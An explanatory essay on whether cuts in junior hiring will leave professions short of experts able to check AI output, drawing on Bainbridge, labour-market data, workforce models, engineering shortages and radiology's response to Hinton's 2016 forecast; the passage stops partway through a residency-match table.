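# Junior training and the future supply of experts able to check AI work

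## Why checking AI work depends on training people years earlier

Most plans for keeping people in charge of artificial intelligence rely on somebody checking what it produces. A hospital wants a doctor to confirm an AI system's finding, and a court wants a lawyer to take responsibility for a brief. People learn to do this checking over years, mostly by working in junior jobs in the same field. AI systems now do a growing part of those jobs. If employers respond by training fewer beginners, a profession could some years later have too few people who can tell good AI output from bad.

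In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own large codebases with and without AI tools. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) recounts that participants found the model missed requirements of backward compatibility, the rule that a new version of a program must keep working with older software built on it. For example, a model asked to tidy a file might delete an odd-looking special case from a function. The new code could be easier to read and pass the tests, yet break years-old software that people outside the project still run, because nobody had written down that the software needed the special case. A newcomer reviewing the change would probably approve it, but a maintainer who dealt with the complaints the last time somebody removed those lines would not. The trial's headline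 result, that developers worked 19% slower with AI, reflects the tools of 2025 and should carry little weight now. Better models make fewer compatibility mistakes, but a reviewer still has to know the software's history to spot the ones that remain.

Verification means judging whether a piece of work is correct and fit for use, and it is a separate job from producing the work. A field's verification capacity is how well the people available can detect specified errors in its work within the time allowed. Some of what a software maintainer knows, for example, is undocumented, but a colleague could write it down. The rest, such as a feel for which changes are risky, is tacit knowledge, a skill that its holder cannot fully write down and that others learn mainly by working alongside them. The philosopher Michael Polanyi held that such an art passes only by example, from master to apprentice.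 The economist Enrique Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, gives an example from investment banking. Filling in a financial model is standard procedure, but it takes judgement to choose the right model and notice an anomaly that the procedure would not reveal.

An expert pipeline is the sequence of study, junior work and supervised practice through which a profession replaces its senior members. The training lag is the time between a person's entry into the field and the point at which they can check others' work unaided. If that lag is ten years, people must enter the field by 2026 to be able to check work in 2036, and recruiting more beginners in 2035 would be too late.

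### Three different shortages

People who worry that there will be too few humans to check AI may mean any of three problems, which have different remedies.

A profession can run short of experts because it took in too few beginners to replace the people leaving. Hardly anyone notices during the years it would have taken to train those beginners, because the existing experts are still working. The shortage is also slow to fix, since new recruits need the same years of training.

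There can also be enough experts on paper, with valid licences and long careers, who have lost some of their skill. This is deskilling, the loss of an ability a person already had, usually through lack of practice. An expert out of practice may recover quite fast, but a refresher course will do little for someone who never learned to do the work. How much deskilling AI causes is unsettled. As evidence, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists one contested study of colonoscopy, a parallel from aviation and some small or correlational findings.

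There may also be many experts in good practice who have more output to check than they can read. This shortage of time can begin in the first week that a firm uses an AI system, because the system produces more drafts without adding reviewers. Training is not a factor at first, but it becomes one when the firm tries to hire more reviewers and finds that too few have been trained.

When an overloaded department lets a bad AI draft through, that may not be evidence of how well the profession trains its juniors. The shortages can also worsen one another, since a department with too few qualified people gives each of them more to check.

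### Bainbridge's warning of 1983

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described all three problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers had automated whatever they could and left the human operator to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Bainbridge pointed out that a plant behaves abnormally during a failure, so the operator needs more skill than usual at that point, despite having had less practice.

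The present worry rests on Bainbridge's account of how operators acquire that skill. She argued that knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked. People taught it as classroom theory, without practical exercises, would not understand much of it or remember it. The automated plants of her day had capable supervisors because those supervisors had once run the process by hand. She reported a concern that the systems were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have".

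Bainbridge also described the other two shortages. An operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become inexperienced at controlling the process, and when he takes over he may make it swing around its target instead of settling smoothly. He also lacks time, because a computer following fully specified rules works faster than a person and weighs more variables, so no one can confirm in real time that it is following them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what standard he should use, and Bainbridge called the task impossible.

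She suggested modest remedies, such as having operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, although simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. She also noted that the best automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may require the most spending on human training.

Only part of Bainbridge's argument applies to checking an AI-drafted contract or a page of generated code. A plant operator may have only seconds, while a lawyer can spend an afternoon on a brief if someone pays for the time. Her argument about successors applies better, and the problem is now worse in one respect. The plants she described still employed the next generation of operators but gave them too little practice, while a firm that hands its junior work to AI may not employ the next generation at all.

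### The argument in five premises

Applied to the professions that now use AI, the argument that human checkers will run short goes as follows.

1. Firms and institutions are training fewer juniors.
2. Seniors come only from juniors.
3. Checking AI output needs skill that people gain by doing the work.
4. The need for human checks will not fall as fast as the supply of checkers.
5. Wages, schools and policy will not correct the shortfall in time.

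The conclusion depends on all five claims, and each could hold in some fields but not others. The claim that seniors come only from juniors is false where people can move in from a neighbouring field, or where simulators and longer schooling can replace the first years of a job.

The claim that checkers must have done the work themselves is open to doubt, since good editors need not be novelists. Ide cites research by Emanuel and colleagues on a large American company, where younger engineers who shared an office with experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. This supports the idea that people learn by working beside experts. But the study measured how well engineers wrote code, so it doesn't show whether someone could learn to review code through shorter training.

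Progress in AI bears most directly on the fourth premise. If AI systems become reliable enough, or good enough at checking each other, a profession could lose half its experts without needing to replace them. Employers still say that human review is important. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in the summer of 2026 and asked how important it was that a human critically review AI results. The average answer was 4.3 out of 5 for simple, standardised tasks and slightly higher for tasks needing judgement. But managers can easily call review important without acting on it, and there is less sign of firms reorganising jobs around it. Margondai and colleagues find that human work shifts towards verification in experiments, but they find barely any such shift in labour-market data. In Denmark, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and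 Vestergaard, 2026) did find early signs of it. By late 2024, about 17% of chatbot users in workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on new tasks because of them, and reviewing AI output was among those tasks.

### Are fewer juniors getting in?

The fullest evidence on junior hiring comes from the American payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs, up from 15%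 in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap opened because hiring fell further in exposed jobs, not because more young people left, as departures fell too. ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that young workers' employment in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year before, the 34th month of contraction in a row. The October update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* puts the past year's fall in the most exposed fifth of occupations at 5.4% for young women and 3.1% for young men. Young women's employment also fell 3.6% in the least exposed fifth, so AI is not the only cause.

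Junior hiring in American jobs exposed to AI could have fallen for several other reasons. Interest rates began rising in March 2022, before ChatGPT, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is still about 18 percentage points after allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and that dropping computer occupations barely changes it. The pandemic boom explains an earlier decline, but employment in exposed occupations had already lost those gains by November 2022 and kept falling. Education is harder to rule out, because the estimate halves after allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation. The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a national household survey: about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, which is statistically indistinguishable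 from zero, compared with 13 in the payroll data. Stanford Digital Economy Lab itself attributes the declines before 2024 mostly to causes other than AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same drop in early-career employment in exposed Danish occupations, but firms that encouraged chatbot use cut no more than firms that did not, and the data rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. Those data end in December 2024, and comparing the two groups of firms would miss any employer in either group that delayed hiring because it expected AI to improve. On balance, the fall in junior hiring in exposed American jobs looks real, but it is still unclear how much of it AI caused.

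The cause of the fall in junior employment matters less for the supply of checkers than how long it lasts, because a graduate whom nobody hired in 2024 missed out on learning on the job whether the reason was AI or interest rates. The payroll figures are also only a rough guide to how many future checkers are being trained, because the most exposed jobs include both software development, where today's beginners are the reviewers of the 2030s, and customer service, where few people are becoming experts in anything that needs checking. In Rost and Stephany's survey of German managers, 31.3% expect AI to reduce their entry-level hiring over the following two years and 5.5% expect AI to increase it. For experienced staff, the figures are 24.9% and 10.1%. Most expect no effect on either group.

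### Why an employer may cut training that society needs

Cutting junior posts can be sensible for a firm, which saves the salaries in the first year and still has all its seniors, but bad for its profession. Ide's model shows why. A beginner usually has no money to pay for training and cannot borrow against the skill she will acquire, since a bank can neither inspect tacit knowledge nor repossess it. Instead, she does long hours of routine work at low effective pay in return for a place next to an expert. A machine that does the routine work better makes her labour worth less and the expertise worth more. A firm that still takes her on bears the cost of supervising her but collects only part of the return, because she can leave. In the research by Emanuel and colleagues, engineers who had worked beside senior colleagues were more likely to be poached. The rest of the return goes to her later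 employers, to herself and to the juniors she will one day train, none of whom has any part in the hiring decision. In Ide's model, the profession can suffer even if the number of junior jobs stays the same, because juniors may move from the best mentors to weaker ones and later pass on what they learned there. The model also allows for AI to save experts so much supervision time that they run more projects and take on more juniors than before. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, but calls that evidence preliminary.

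## How cuts in junior hiring become shortages of senior experts

A cut in junior hiring takes years to reach the senior ranks, and the shortage it causes there takes even longer to clear. A stock-and-flow model gives a rough idea of both delays. It treats a workforce as a quantity (the stock) that changes through yearly entries and exits (the flows). A profession's seniors this year are last year's seniors who stayed, plus the juniors who have just qualified:

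S(t) = (1 − d) × S(t − 1) + q × H(t − L)

S(t) is the number of seniors at the end of year t, and d is the share of seniors who leave each year. L is the training lag in years, H(t − L) is the number of juniors who started L years earlier, and q is the share of those juniors who become senior.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical field with 1,000 seniors, 5% leave each year. Employers hire 100 juniors a year, and half of them become senior after eight years. Each year, 50 new seniors replace the 50 who leave, so the total stays at 1,000.

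Suppose employers halve junior hiring for five years and then go back to 100 a year. The number of seniors stays the same for the first eight years, because everyone who qualifies in that time started before the cut. The first smaller intake qualifies in year 9, when 50 seniors leave as usual but only 25 juniors replace them, so the number of seniors drops to 975. It reaches its lowest point, about 887, in year 13, although hiring returned to normal in year 6.

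The recovery is slower than the fall. Fifty juniors a year qualify again, but that is only enough to replace the seniors who leave a field of 1,000. The total rises slowly because 5% of a smaller field is slightly fewer than 50 people. In the first year of recovery, 44 seniors leave and 50 arrive, a gain of six. The shortfall from 1,000 shrinks by 5% a year, so half of it remains 13 to 14 years after the low point.

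If employers never restore hiring, the number of seniors falls towards 500, the point at which 25 people leave each year and 25 arrive.

| End of year | Seniors after a five-year cut | Seniors after a permanent cut |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 975 | 975 |
| 13 | 887 | 887 |
| 20 | 921 | 770 |
| 27 | 945 | 689 |
| 40 | 972 | 597 |

The two columns are identical through year 13, so the number of seniors wouldn't show whether the cut was temporary until year 14, whereas hiring figures would show it in year 6.

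Halving junior hiring is a severe cut. If hiring were instead 19% lower for five years, matching the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for young workers in exposed American jobs, the field in the example would bottom out at about 957 seniors. Even a 19% cut may be larger than what has happened in some places. Rost and Stephany cite studies that find no distinct fall in junior hiring since language models arrived, and another that finds fewer job adverts in exposed occupations but no significantly steeper drop for junior posts than for senior ones. An equal drop would still reduce the supply of future seniors, because that supply depends on how many juniors start, not on their share of all hiring.

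A field can limit the fall in senior numbers sooner than extra hiring can, since new juniors take eight years to become seniors. If half of the seniors who would have left in years 9 to 13 stayed on, 25 people would leave and 25 would arrive each year, so the total would not fall, although those who put off retirement might later all leave at once. Employers could also try to get more of each small intake through to senior level. If they wait until year 13, when the shortage is worst, to hire more juniors, they must hire 250 that year instead of 100 to bring the field back to 1,000 seniors in year 21.

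### When the work to be checked also grows

AI systems add to the work that seniors have to check. Suppose that work doubles by year 13. Without the hiring cut, each senior would then have twice the original load. With the cut, each would have about 2.25 times the original load, because 887 seniors would be sharing work that would take 2,000 at the original load. Most of the increase comes from the extra output, so the field would be short of reviewers' time even if it had never cut hiring. A permanent cut would matter more over time. If the work stayed at double its original level, each senior would have 2.9 times the original load in year 27 and about 3.35 times in year 40.

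Tools may also let each expert check more work, for example by finding the relevant precedent for a lawyer or running tests that a software reviewer used to run by hand. If the amount of work stayed the same, a 13% rise in checks per expert by year 13 would cancel the effect of the hiring cut. If the work doubled, checks per expert would have to rise by about 125% by then, or 6.5% a year, compared with 5.5% a year without the cut. On these figures, a field that could manage the growth in AI output could probably manage a five-year hiring cut too.

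The calculation is valid only if reviewers check as well as before. A reviewer who signs off twice as many documents but misses more mistakes may have added nothing. The calculation also omits any reserve of skill a field needs for when an automated checker fails.

The example also assumes, for simplicity, that employers cut and restore hiring on fixed dates, that juniors learn at the same rate whatever work they do, and that all seniors are equally good. Economists have built models that relax these assumptions, and they disagree about whether a shortage would correct itself.

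### Firms that freeze hiring and then rush to catch up

Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, let firms decide how many juniors to hire. Each firm in their model has a fixed number of tasks to complete. A senior can do more of them than a junior, and a junior who gets work has a certain chance of becoming a senior in the next period. The number of seniors follows the same bookkeeping as in the worked example. In the long run, this settles how many juniors a firm needs for each senior:

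juniors per senior = d_h ÷ [q × (1 − d_l)]

Here d_h is the share of seniors who leave in each period, d_l is the share of juniors who leave, and q is a junior's chance of qualifying. A firm with more juniors than seniors is a pyramid, and consultants have started to call a firm with fewer juniors than seniors a diamond.

Productivity does not appear in the formula. If AI makes everyone more productive, the firm ends up smaller but needs as many juniors per senior as before, because seniors leave at the same rate. If AI helps juniors qualify sooner, however, the firm needs fewer of them per senior to replace those who leave, and it may permanently become diamond-shaped.

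Hiring can swing sharply before it reaches that long-run state. When AI arrives, a firm still has all the seniors it trained earlier, and each can now do more, which leaves less work for juniors. In one simulation, AI raises a senior's output by 73% and a junior's by 2%. The firms start with about 41 seniors and 43 juniors, and the number of juniors immediately drops below one. By the next period only 24 seniors remain, fewer than the 29 needed in the long run, so the firms take on 40 juniors. In the period after that, they have 30 seniors and cut back to 26 juniors, and the swings then fade.

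In a second simulation, AI helps juniors much more than seniors. The number of juniors falls from 43 to 30 and then climbs smoothly to about 36. Large swings occur when AI makes one senior worth many juniors.

The model's periods have no fixed length, but 41% of seniors leave in each one. At the worked example's rate of 5% a year, that would take about ten years, so a hiring freeze and the rush that follows could take up most of a career. Friebel and colleagues call the people who start out during a freeze a "lost cohort". They find few jobs and little chance to learn, while those who start one period later benefit from the shortage of seniors. If AI speeds up learning enough, the model alternates forever between a surplus of seniors, with no junior hiring, and a shortage.

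Junior hiring can rise before it freezes. In a version of the model where new firms can enter the market, AI lowers prices. If customers respond by buying much more, the new firms need staff, and junior hiring rises at first. The freeze comes once those juniors have become seniors.

Friebel and colleagues compare the model with American job adverts from 2018 to 2025, covering 55 technology firms and 605 financial ones. After 2022, more firms in both sectors stopped advertising junior jobs or cut those adverts by at least 80%, and the ratio of junior to senior adverts fell. They think a lasting fall in that ratio fits faster learning better than higher productivity, but they stress that the figures are only descriptive. Three years of data are too few to show whether the fall will last, because the start of a temporary freeze would look the same.

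This model gives some reason to doubt the fifth premise of the argument, that wages, schools and policy will not correct the shortfall in time. In the model, firms start hiring juniors again on their own when seniors run short, because juniors have to take over the tasks that the missing seniors would have done. But the model assumes that AI makes people more productive and never does a task alone. If a firm can give those tasks to an AI system, a shortage of seniors creates no junior jobs and the recovery may not happen.

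In the model, enough juniors can also substitute for a senior. This assumption is reasonable for drafting documents but much less so for checking them, because ten people who cannot recognise an error will miss it just as one would. In another version of the model, where seniors and juniors complement each other, the long-run ratio of juniors to seniors stays the same.

The correction also comes late. Friebel and colleagues consider firms that have a reason to train their own seniors, who are worth more to them than outsiders. Even these firms do not hire spare juniors ahead of a shortage, because a spare junior's future benefit is smaller than the wage.

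### Juniors who do not get enough practice

Restoring the number of junior jobs would not be enough if the people in them no longer did the work that teaches them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put this into an equation for the growth of human expertise:

change in expertise = δ × (study)^γ × (work + σ × simulation)^(1 − γ) − d × expertise

Study, work and simulation are amounts of time. The overall rate of learning is δ, and the rate at which expertise wears away is d. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much theory matters compared with practice, so it would be high for theoretical physics and low for running a new business. The number σ, also between 0 and 1, measures how realistic a simulation is. If σ is 0.5, two hours in a simulator teach as much as one hour of real work.

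Because the equation multiplies study by practice, neither can fully replace the other. If they matter equally, halving practice reduces the yearly gain in expertise by 29%. If γ is 0.2, so that practice matters four times as much, the reduction is 43%. Without practice, the gain is zero however long people study, and existing expertise declines. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Missing Junior Loop" to describe how firms give routine work to AI because it is cheaper, and so remove the practice that would have produced people able to check the AI.

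They propose replacing the lost work with simulation, which AI could make cheaper and more realistic. A trainee lawyer could review hundreds of invented contracts with known mistakes and find out at once which mistakes she had missed. That might teach her faster than waiting for real mistakes to turn up. But juniors used to earn a wage while learning, and a trainee in a simulator produces nothing to sell, so somebody has to pay for the training. Bainbridge's objection that a simulator cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen also still applies.

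The equation is an assumption about learning, and its results depend heavily on γ and σ, which vary between professions and are hard to measure. It has no training lag, so an hour of practice adds to expertise immediately. It also combines everyone's expertise into a single total, so a veteran losing skill looks the same as a beginner who never gained it. The equation is more useful for showing why practice matters than for predicting a shortage in a particular field.

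*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) attempts a forecast using a model of a single firm. In the model, juniors become seniors only by practising on tasks that AI does not cover, and AI covers more tasks every year. Junior numbers are lowest in 2027, then recover relative to seniors because juniors using AI can cheaply do work that once needed a senior. By 2035 juniors make up 66% of staff, up from 58%. Yet from 2032 the firm has fewer seniors than it needs, and the share of its work left undone grows from 1.5% in 2035 to 9% in 2050.

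The model's dates deserve little confidence, because Catrinescu assumes the speed of AI adoption and describes the speed at which AI absorbs tacit skills as the model's least certain number. The more useful result is that junior jobs could become a larger share of employment while the shortage of experts got worse, so a government that judged the problem by counting junior jobs would wrongly think it was over.

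In the standard account of a labour market, a shortage of experts raises their pay, which attracts more people into training. Catalini and colleagues describe how this can fail. In their model, the cost of checking work is the expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes for an error to come to light, divided by the expert's experience. More experienced people check faster but charge more. An expert who works twice as fast but charges three times as much costs 50% more per check. If a check costs more than the firm is willing to spend, the firm can use the AI's output unchecked.

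High pay could therefore reduce the demand for checking before it increases the supply of checkers. A company producing marketing reports can simply check less, but a hospital cannot easily do so if the law requires a doctor's signature. Employers that cut back on checking would not be trying to hire, so there would be no vacancies to signal a shortage. These experts may also be supplying the training data for systems that will replace them, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Codifier's Curse".

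### Enough juniors, but weaker teachers

The worked example counts every senior equally, whoever trained her. Ide's model can quantify the loss when juniors keep their jobs but move to weaker mentors. People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts, and each novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert she worked for. The best experts raise the skill level of the whole profession because each trains more than one successor.

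Ide's numerical illustration shows how automation slows this down. At first each working expert needs 1.7 novices, so the best 59% of experts are enough to employ all the novices, and the rest teach nobody. Automation then reduces the need to 1.2 novices per expert. All the novices still find places, but 83% of experts now take them on, including many who were not good enough before.

In this illustration, output immediately rises by 68%, partly because machines do the automated tasks better and partly because more experts are producing. But growth falls from about 30% per period to 10%. By the third period after the change, output is slightly below what it would have been without automation, and it falls further behind after that. The discount rate implies periods of ten years, so the loss takes about 30 years to appear. Ide chose the values to show the mechanism and does not present them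 as a forecast.

If the same is true of checking, a profession could keep all 1,000 of its seniors while each generation caught fewer mistakes. The decline would not show up as unfilled jobs, and the missed errors might not be discovered for years.

The evidence that AI is moving juniors to weaker teachers is mostly anecdotal so far, such as press reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. Ide cites evidence that first jobs affect later careers. One study found that economists who graduated when universities were hiring little started at lower-ranked institutions and later produced less research. In Spain, people whose first employer happened to be larger went on to earn more.

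The assumption that a novice becomes exactly as good as her mentor is strong, because pupils can overtake their teachers and AI might become a good teacher. Ide also considers cases where the damage is smaller. Automating tasks from which novices learn nothing does not harm learning, and an expert with fewer novices may give each of them more attention.

AI could also save experts enough time to take on more novices, but Ide finds that this fails in two situations. If the machine is barely better than a novice, it saves the expert little time. The saving may also be too small if novices still do tasks that delay each project, because the expert must wait for those tasks however fast the machine is.

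In this model, higher wages for experts do not solve the problem, so the model is the strongest support for the fifth premise. When expertise becomes more valuable, novices are more eager to work beside the best experts, but all they can offer in return is still cheap labour, and their wage cannot fall below zero. Since automation has made that labour less useful, the best experts take fewer novices than would be good for the profession. Ide suggests subsidies for junior jobs with strong mentors, public money for training along the lines of medical residencies, and in some cases taxes or limits on tools that automate entry-level work.

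### Engineers and the boom-and-bust cycle

Evidence from engineering suggests that training does respond to pay. The economist Richard Freeman described how in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976), using data on engineering graduates. The National Academy of Engineering's *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* (2018) illustrates the cycle with the founding of NASA in 1958. Demand for engineers jumps, but a degree takes four years, so at first employers can only bid up the pay of existing engineers. High pay draws more students into engineering. Four years later they all graduate together, pay drops and people complain of a glut. Enrolment then falls, which leads to the next shortage. On a graph of pay against employment, the path spirals inwards like a cobweb.

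The Virginia Tech thesis *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* (1988) repeated Freeman's analysis for 1948 to 1972 and extended it to 1986. The model closely matched the rises and falls in enrolment. But in the simplest version of the cycle, students are rather naive, since they look at current pay and ignore everyone else about to make the same choice.

Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that American data fit reasonably well with the assumption that students try to forecast demand. Enrolment was very sensitive to career prospects. Students who expect a glut are less likely to enrol, which limits the glut and lets the market settle faster. Ryoo and Rosen concluded that governments should not subsidise training ahead of demand unless they know more about the future than the people in the market.

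Past warnings of shortages give some reason to be sceptical of predictions that experts will become scarce. According to Kuehn and Salzman (2018), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, American policymakers worried about a shortage of engineers and scientists for most of the decades after the Second World War, above all when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Economists who examined pay, employment and graduate numbers found little sign of a shortage.

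Petroleum engineering had a real shortage, and the market's response eventually produced too many graduates. Oil companies hired few petroleum engineers during the years of low prices that followed the shocks of the late 1970s and 1980s. According to JPT's *Petroleum Engineering Graduation Rate Exceeds Demand*, the industry began to confront the need to replace its ageing workforce only after 2000, when prices rose. *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* (Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn, 2018) reports that hiring and starting salaries then rose dramatically, and that American universities quadrupled their output of petroleum graduates between 2003 and 2013, almost entirely with American students. Marketplace (2011) reported nearly 1,200 degrees in the spring of that year, up from fewer than 500 in 2003. Kuehn and Salzman found that pay barely rose in most other branches of engineering.

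Then oil prices fell, and there were more graduates than jobs. JPT's *Fewer Grads + More Jobs* (2018) reported that American universities expected the number of petroleum graduates to fall from nearly 2,000 in 2019 to fewer than 1,000 a year within three years, just as employers were starting to hire again. Each teacher also had many more students than before, because universities had not added teachers as fast as students during the boom.

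A field short of experts who can check AI work could overshoot in the same way. In the worked example, hiring 250 juniors in year 13 is enough to end the shortage in year 21. Employers who saw no improvement in the meantime might keep hiring 250 a year until year 20. By year 28 the field would have about 1,450 seniors, nearly 50% more than it started with.

The engineers are good evidence that schools can respond to demand. Students chose fields that paid better, and universities made room for them even in a small specialism. Skilled immigration can speed up the response. The National Academy of Engineering notes that it can add engineers within about a year, although it only helps a profession if another country has trained the people it needs. A National Academies discussion of Ryoo and Rosen's work lists factors that slow the response, including students not knowing which fields are opening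 up and institutions that keep wages from changing.

The comparison is weaker for the supply of experts, because the petroleum engineering figures count graduates, who still needed years of experience before they could check other people's work. If students in the worked example responded as soon as the shortage appeared in year 9, they would graduate in year 13 and become senior in year 21. Ryoo and Rosen's students might foresee the shortage and start sooner, but they would still need someone to hire them.

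Oil companies raised starting salaries to attract young engineers. A shortage of people to check AI output would raise the pay of seniors, but might do little for beginners if AI was doing the work they used to do. Catrinescu collects American figures that point in this direction. In May 2026, the jobs site Indeed had 7.5% fewer entry-level adverts than a year before and 14.7% more senior ones. People with more than ten years' experience made up 30% of applicants for the entry-level jobs.

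Junior hiring also shows signs of recovery. In a spring 2026 survey that Catrinescu cites, the typical American employer planned to hire 5.6% more new graduates that year, whereas the previous autumn it had planned to hire 2.4% fewer. If the recovery continues and the new recruits get real practice, the drop in the number of future experts could be small. The fifth premise is most plausible in fields where senior pay rises but junior hiring does not, because students in those fields have a good reason to train but no job in which to finish their training.

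## Radiology: a forecast of replacement and its effect on who trained

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". As the podcast Data Skeptic quotes him, he thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years, though it might take ten. If enough medical students had followed this advice, there could have been a shortage of radiologists before AI was ready to replace any of them.

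The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that neither of the AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected. Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on what AI could learn to do, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do and on how hospitals and insurers work.

After medical school, an American radiologist usually spends a year in general medicine and four in radiology, so a country that followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists and then changed its mind would wait five years for new ones. A commenter in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* recalls him adding that there were plenty of radiologists already, but that supply would shrink as they retired.

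Hinton's ten years ended in 2026. In May 2025, he had already told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he said elsewhere that he had underestimated the time needed by a factor of about three, which would move his five-year forecast to about 2031.

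### Pay, vacancies and the use of AI since 2016

American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In May 2026 a recruitment site counted 7,469 open posts, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Christoph Herpfer, an economist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists had grown by about 10% in ten years but the country still had a huge shortage. Demand had grown faster than supply because Americans were getting older, more of them had health insurance and hospitals were doing more scans.

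Radiologists do use AI, and the tools have improved. Gans quotes the writer Deena Mousa, who found in 2025 that most tools answered a single question about one type of image, such as whether a chest scan showed lung nodules. A radiologist would have needed dozens of these tools to cover a day's work. In September 2026, *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) described systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans to the front of the queue, and some that draft a preliminary interpretation.

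Better tools have not removed the need for radiologists, partly because reading scans takes up only about a third of their time, according to Mousa. They also supervise examinations, advise other doctors and teach. By law, Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. Private insurers are wary of covering diagnosis by AI alone, because one faulty system could harm many patients at once. High pay and long-standing vacancies are therefore weak evidence about how well AI reads scans, though they do show that hospitals with AI still need radiologists.

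### What students said about AI

Surveys suggest that fear of replacement put some medical students off radiology. In 2018, Gong and colleagues surveyed students across Canada. *Growing student interest in radiology amidst AI fears* (2019) reports that 56% of those interested in radiology were worried about choosing it, and a further 16% had dropped it as their first choice because they feared AI would displace radiologists. In Britain, Sit and colleagues found that 49% of 484 students were less likely to consider radiology because of AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. team analyzes medical students' views on AI, radiology*. In the United States, Park and colleagues surveyed more than 150 members of student radiology groups. Ridley's *Are U.S. medical students avoiding radiology due to AI?* reports that nearly half were less enthusiastic about radiology because of AI.

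Sit and colleagues also found that the 45 students who had received some teaching about AI were more likely to consider radiology. But none of that teaching was a compulsory part of their degree, so students already keen on medical technology may have sought it out.

A more recent Canadian survey of 401 students and residents (doctors in specialist training) found a milder effect, according to the imaging company RT Medical. Only 2.5% called AI extremely influential in their choice of specialty, and 57% called its influence slight or moderate. Among those drawn to radiology, a third said AI had discouraged them and 13% said it had encouraged them. Students who thought AI would reduce demand for radiologists were half as likely to be interested in the field. RT Medical sees this as a sign that the belief alone can change career choices, but the lack of interest could also come first, since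 students who never liked radiology have less reason to question a prediction of its decline.

### What students did in the residency match

New American doctors enter specialist training through an annual match. Applicants rank the training programmes they want, programmes rank the applicants, and an algorithm pairs them. The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which runs the match, publishes the results, so researchers can compare what students said with what they did.

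Interest in radiology had already fallen before Hinton spoke. According to NRMP's *Main Match Results and Data 2015* (2015), hospitals offered 999 places in the March 2015 match on the main route into diagnostic radiology, which trainees start after a year of general medicine. They filled 86.3% of these, down from 94.2% the year before. Students graduating from American medical schools filled 58% of the places, a record low. Shi (2015), in *May the Match Be Ever In Your Favor*, called the year's 1,141 applicants the fewest in 15 years.

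The most likely cause was a poor job market. In *Results of the 2015 Survey*, senior trainees across North America said that prospects were improving but still discouraged students from entering radiology. RT Medical instead links a dip in applications to excitement over IBM's Watson system at a radiology conference in 2015, but that conference takes place in late November, eight months after the low point in the match.

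The recovery also started before the forecast. AuntMinnie's *New data from Match 2018 underscore radiology's rebound* (2018) tracks a smaller route that trainees enter straight from medical school. Hospitals filled 90.2% of those places in 2015, 93.4% in March 2016, 99.2% in 2017 and all of them in 2018. *Growing student interest in radiology amidst AI fears* reports that applications rose 39% between 2015 and 2018, although its totals appear to count people twice if they applied through both routes.

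NRMP's *Results and Data 2019 Main Residency Match* (2019) avoids that problem by listing each route separately. The main route had 1,520 applicants in 2019, a third more than in 2015, while applicants to all specialties had grown by only 10%. In 2015, 3.8% of graduating American students who took part in the match applied through the main radiology route. The share rose to 4.9% in 2019 and was 5.0% in 2026, by the figures in NRMP's *Results and Data 2026 Main Residency Match* (2026). (These shares leave out graduates of osteopathic schools, whom NRMP counts separately.)

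The table covers all routes into diagnostic radiology. Its figures come from NRMP and from APDR, the association of American radiology programme directors. APDR counts applicants when they apply, not when they rank programmes.

| Match year | Places offered | Places empty after the main round | Applicants per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,099 | 10 | 1.8 |
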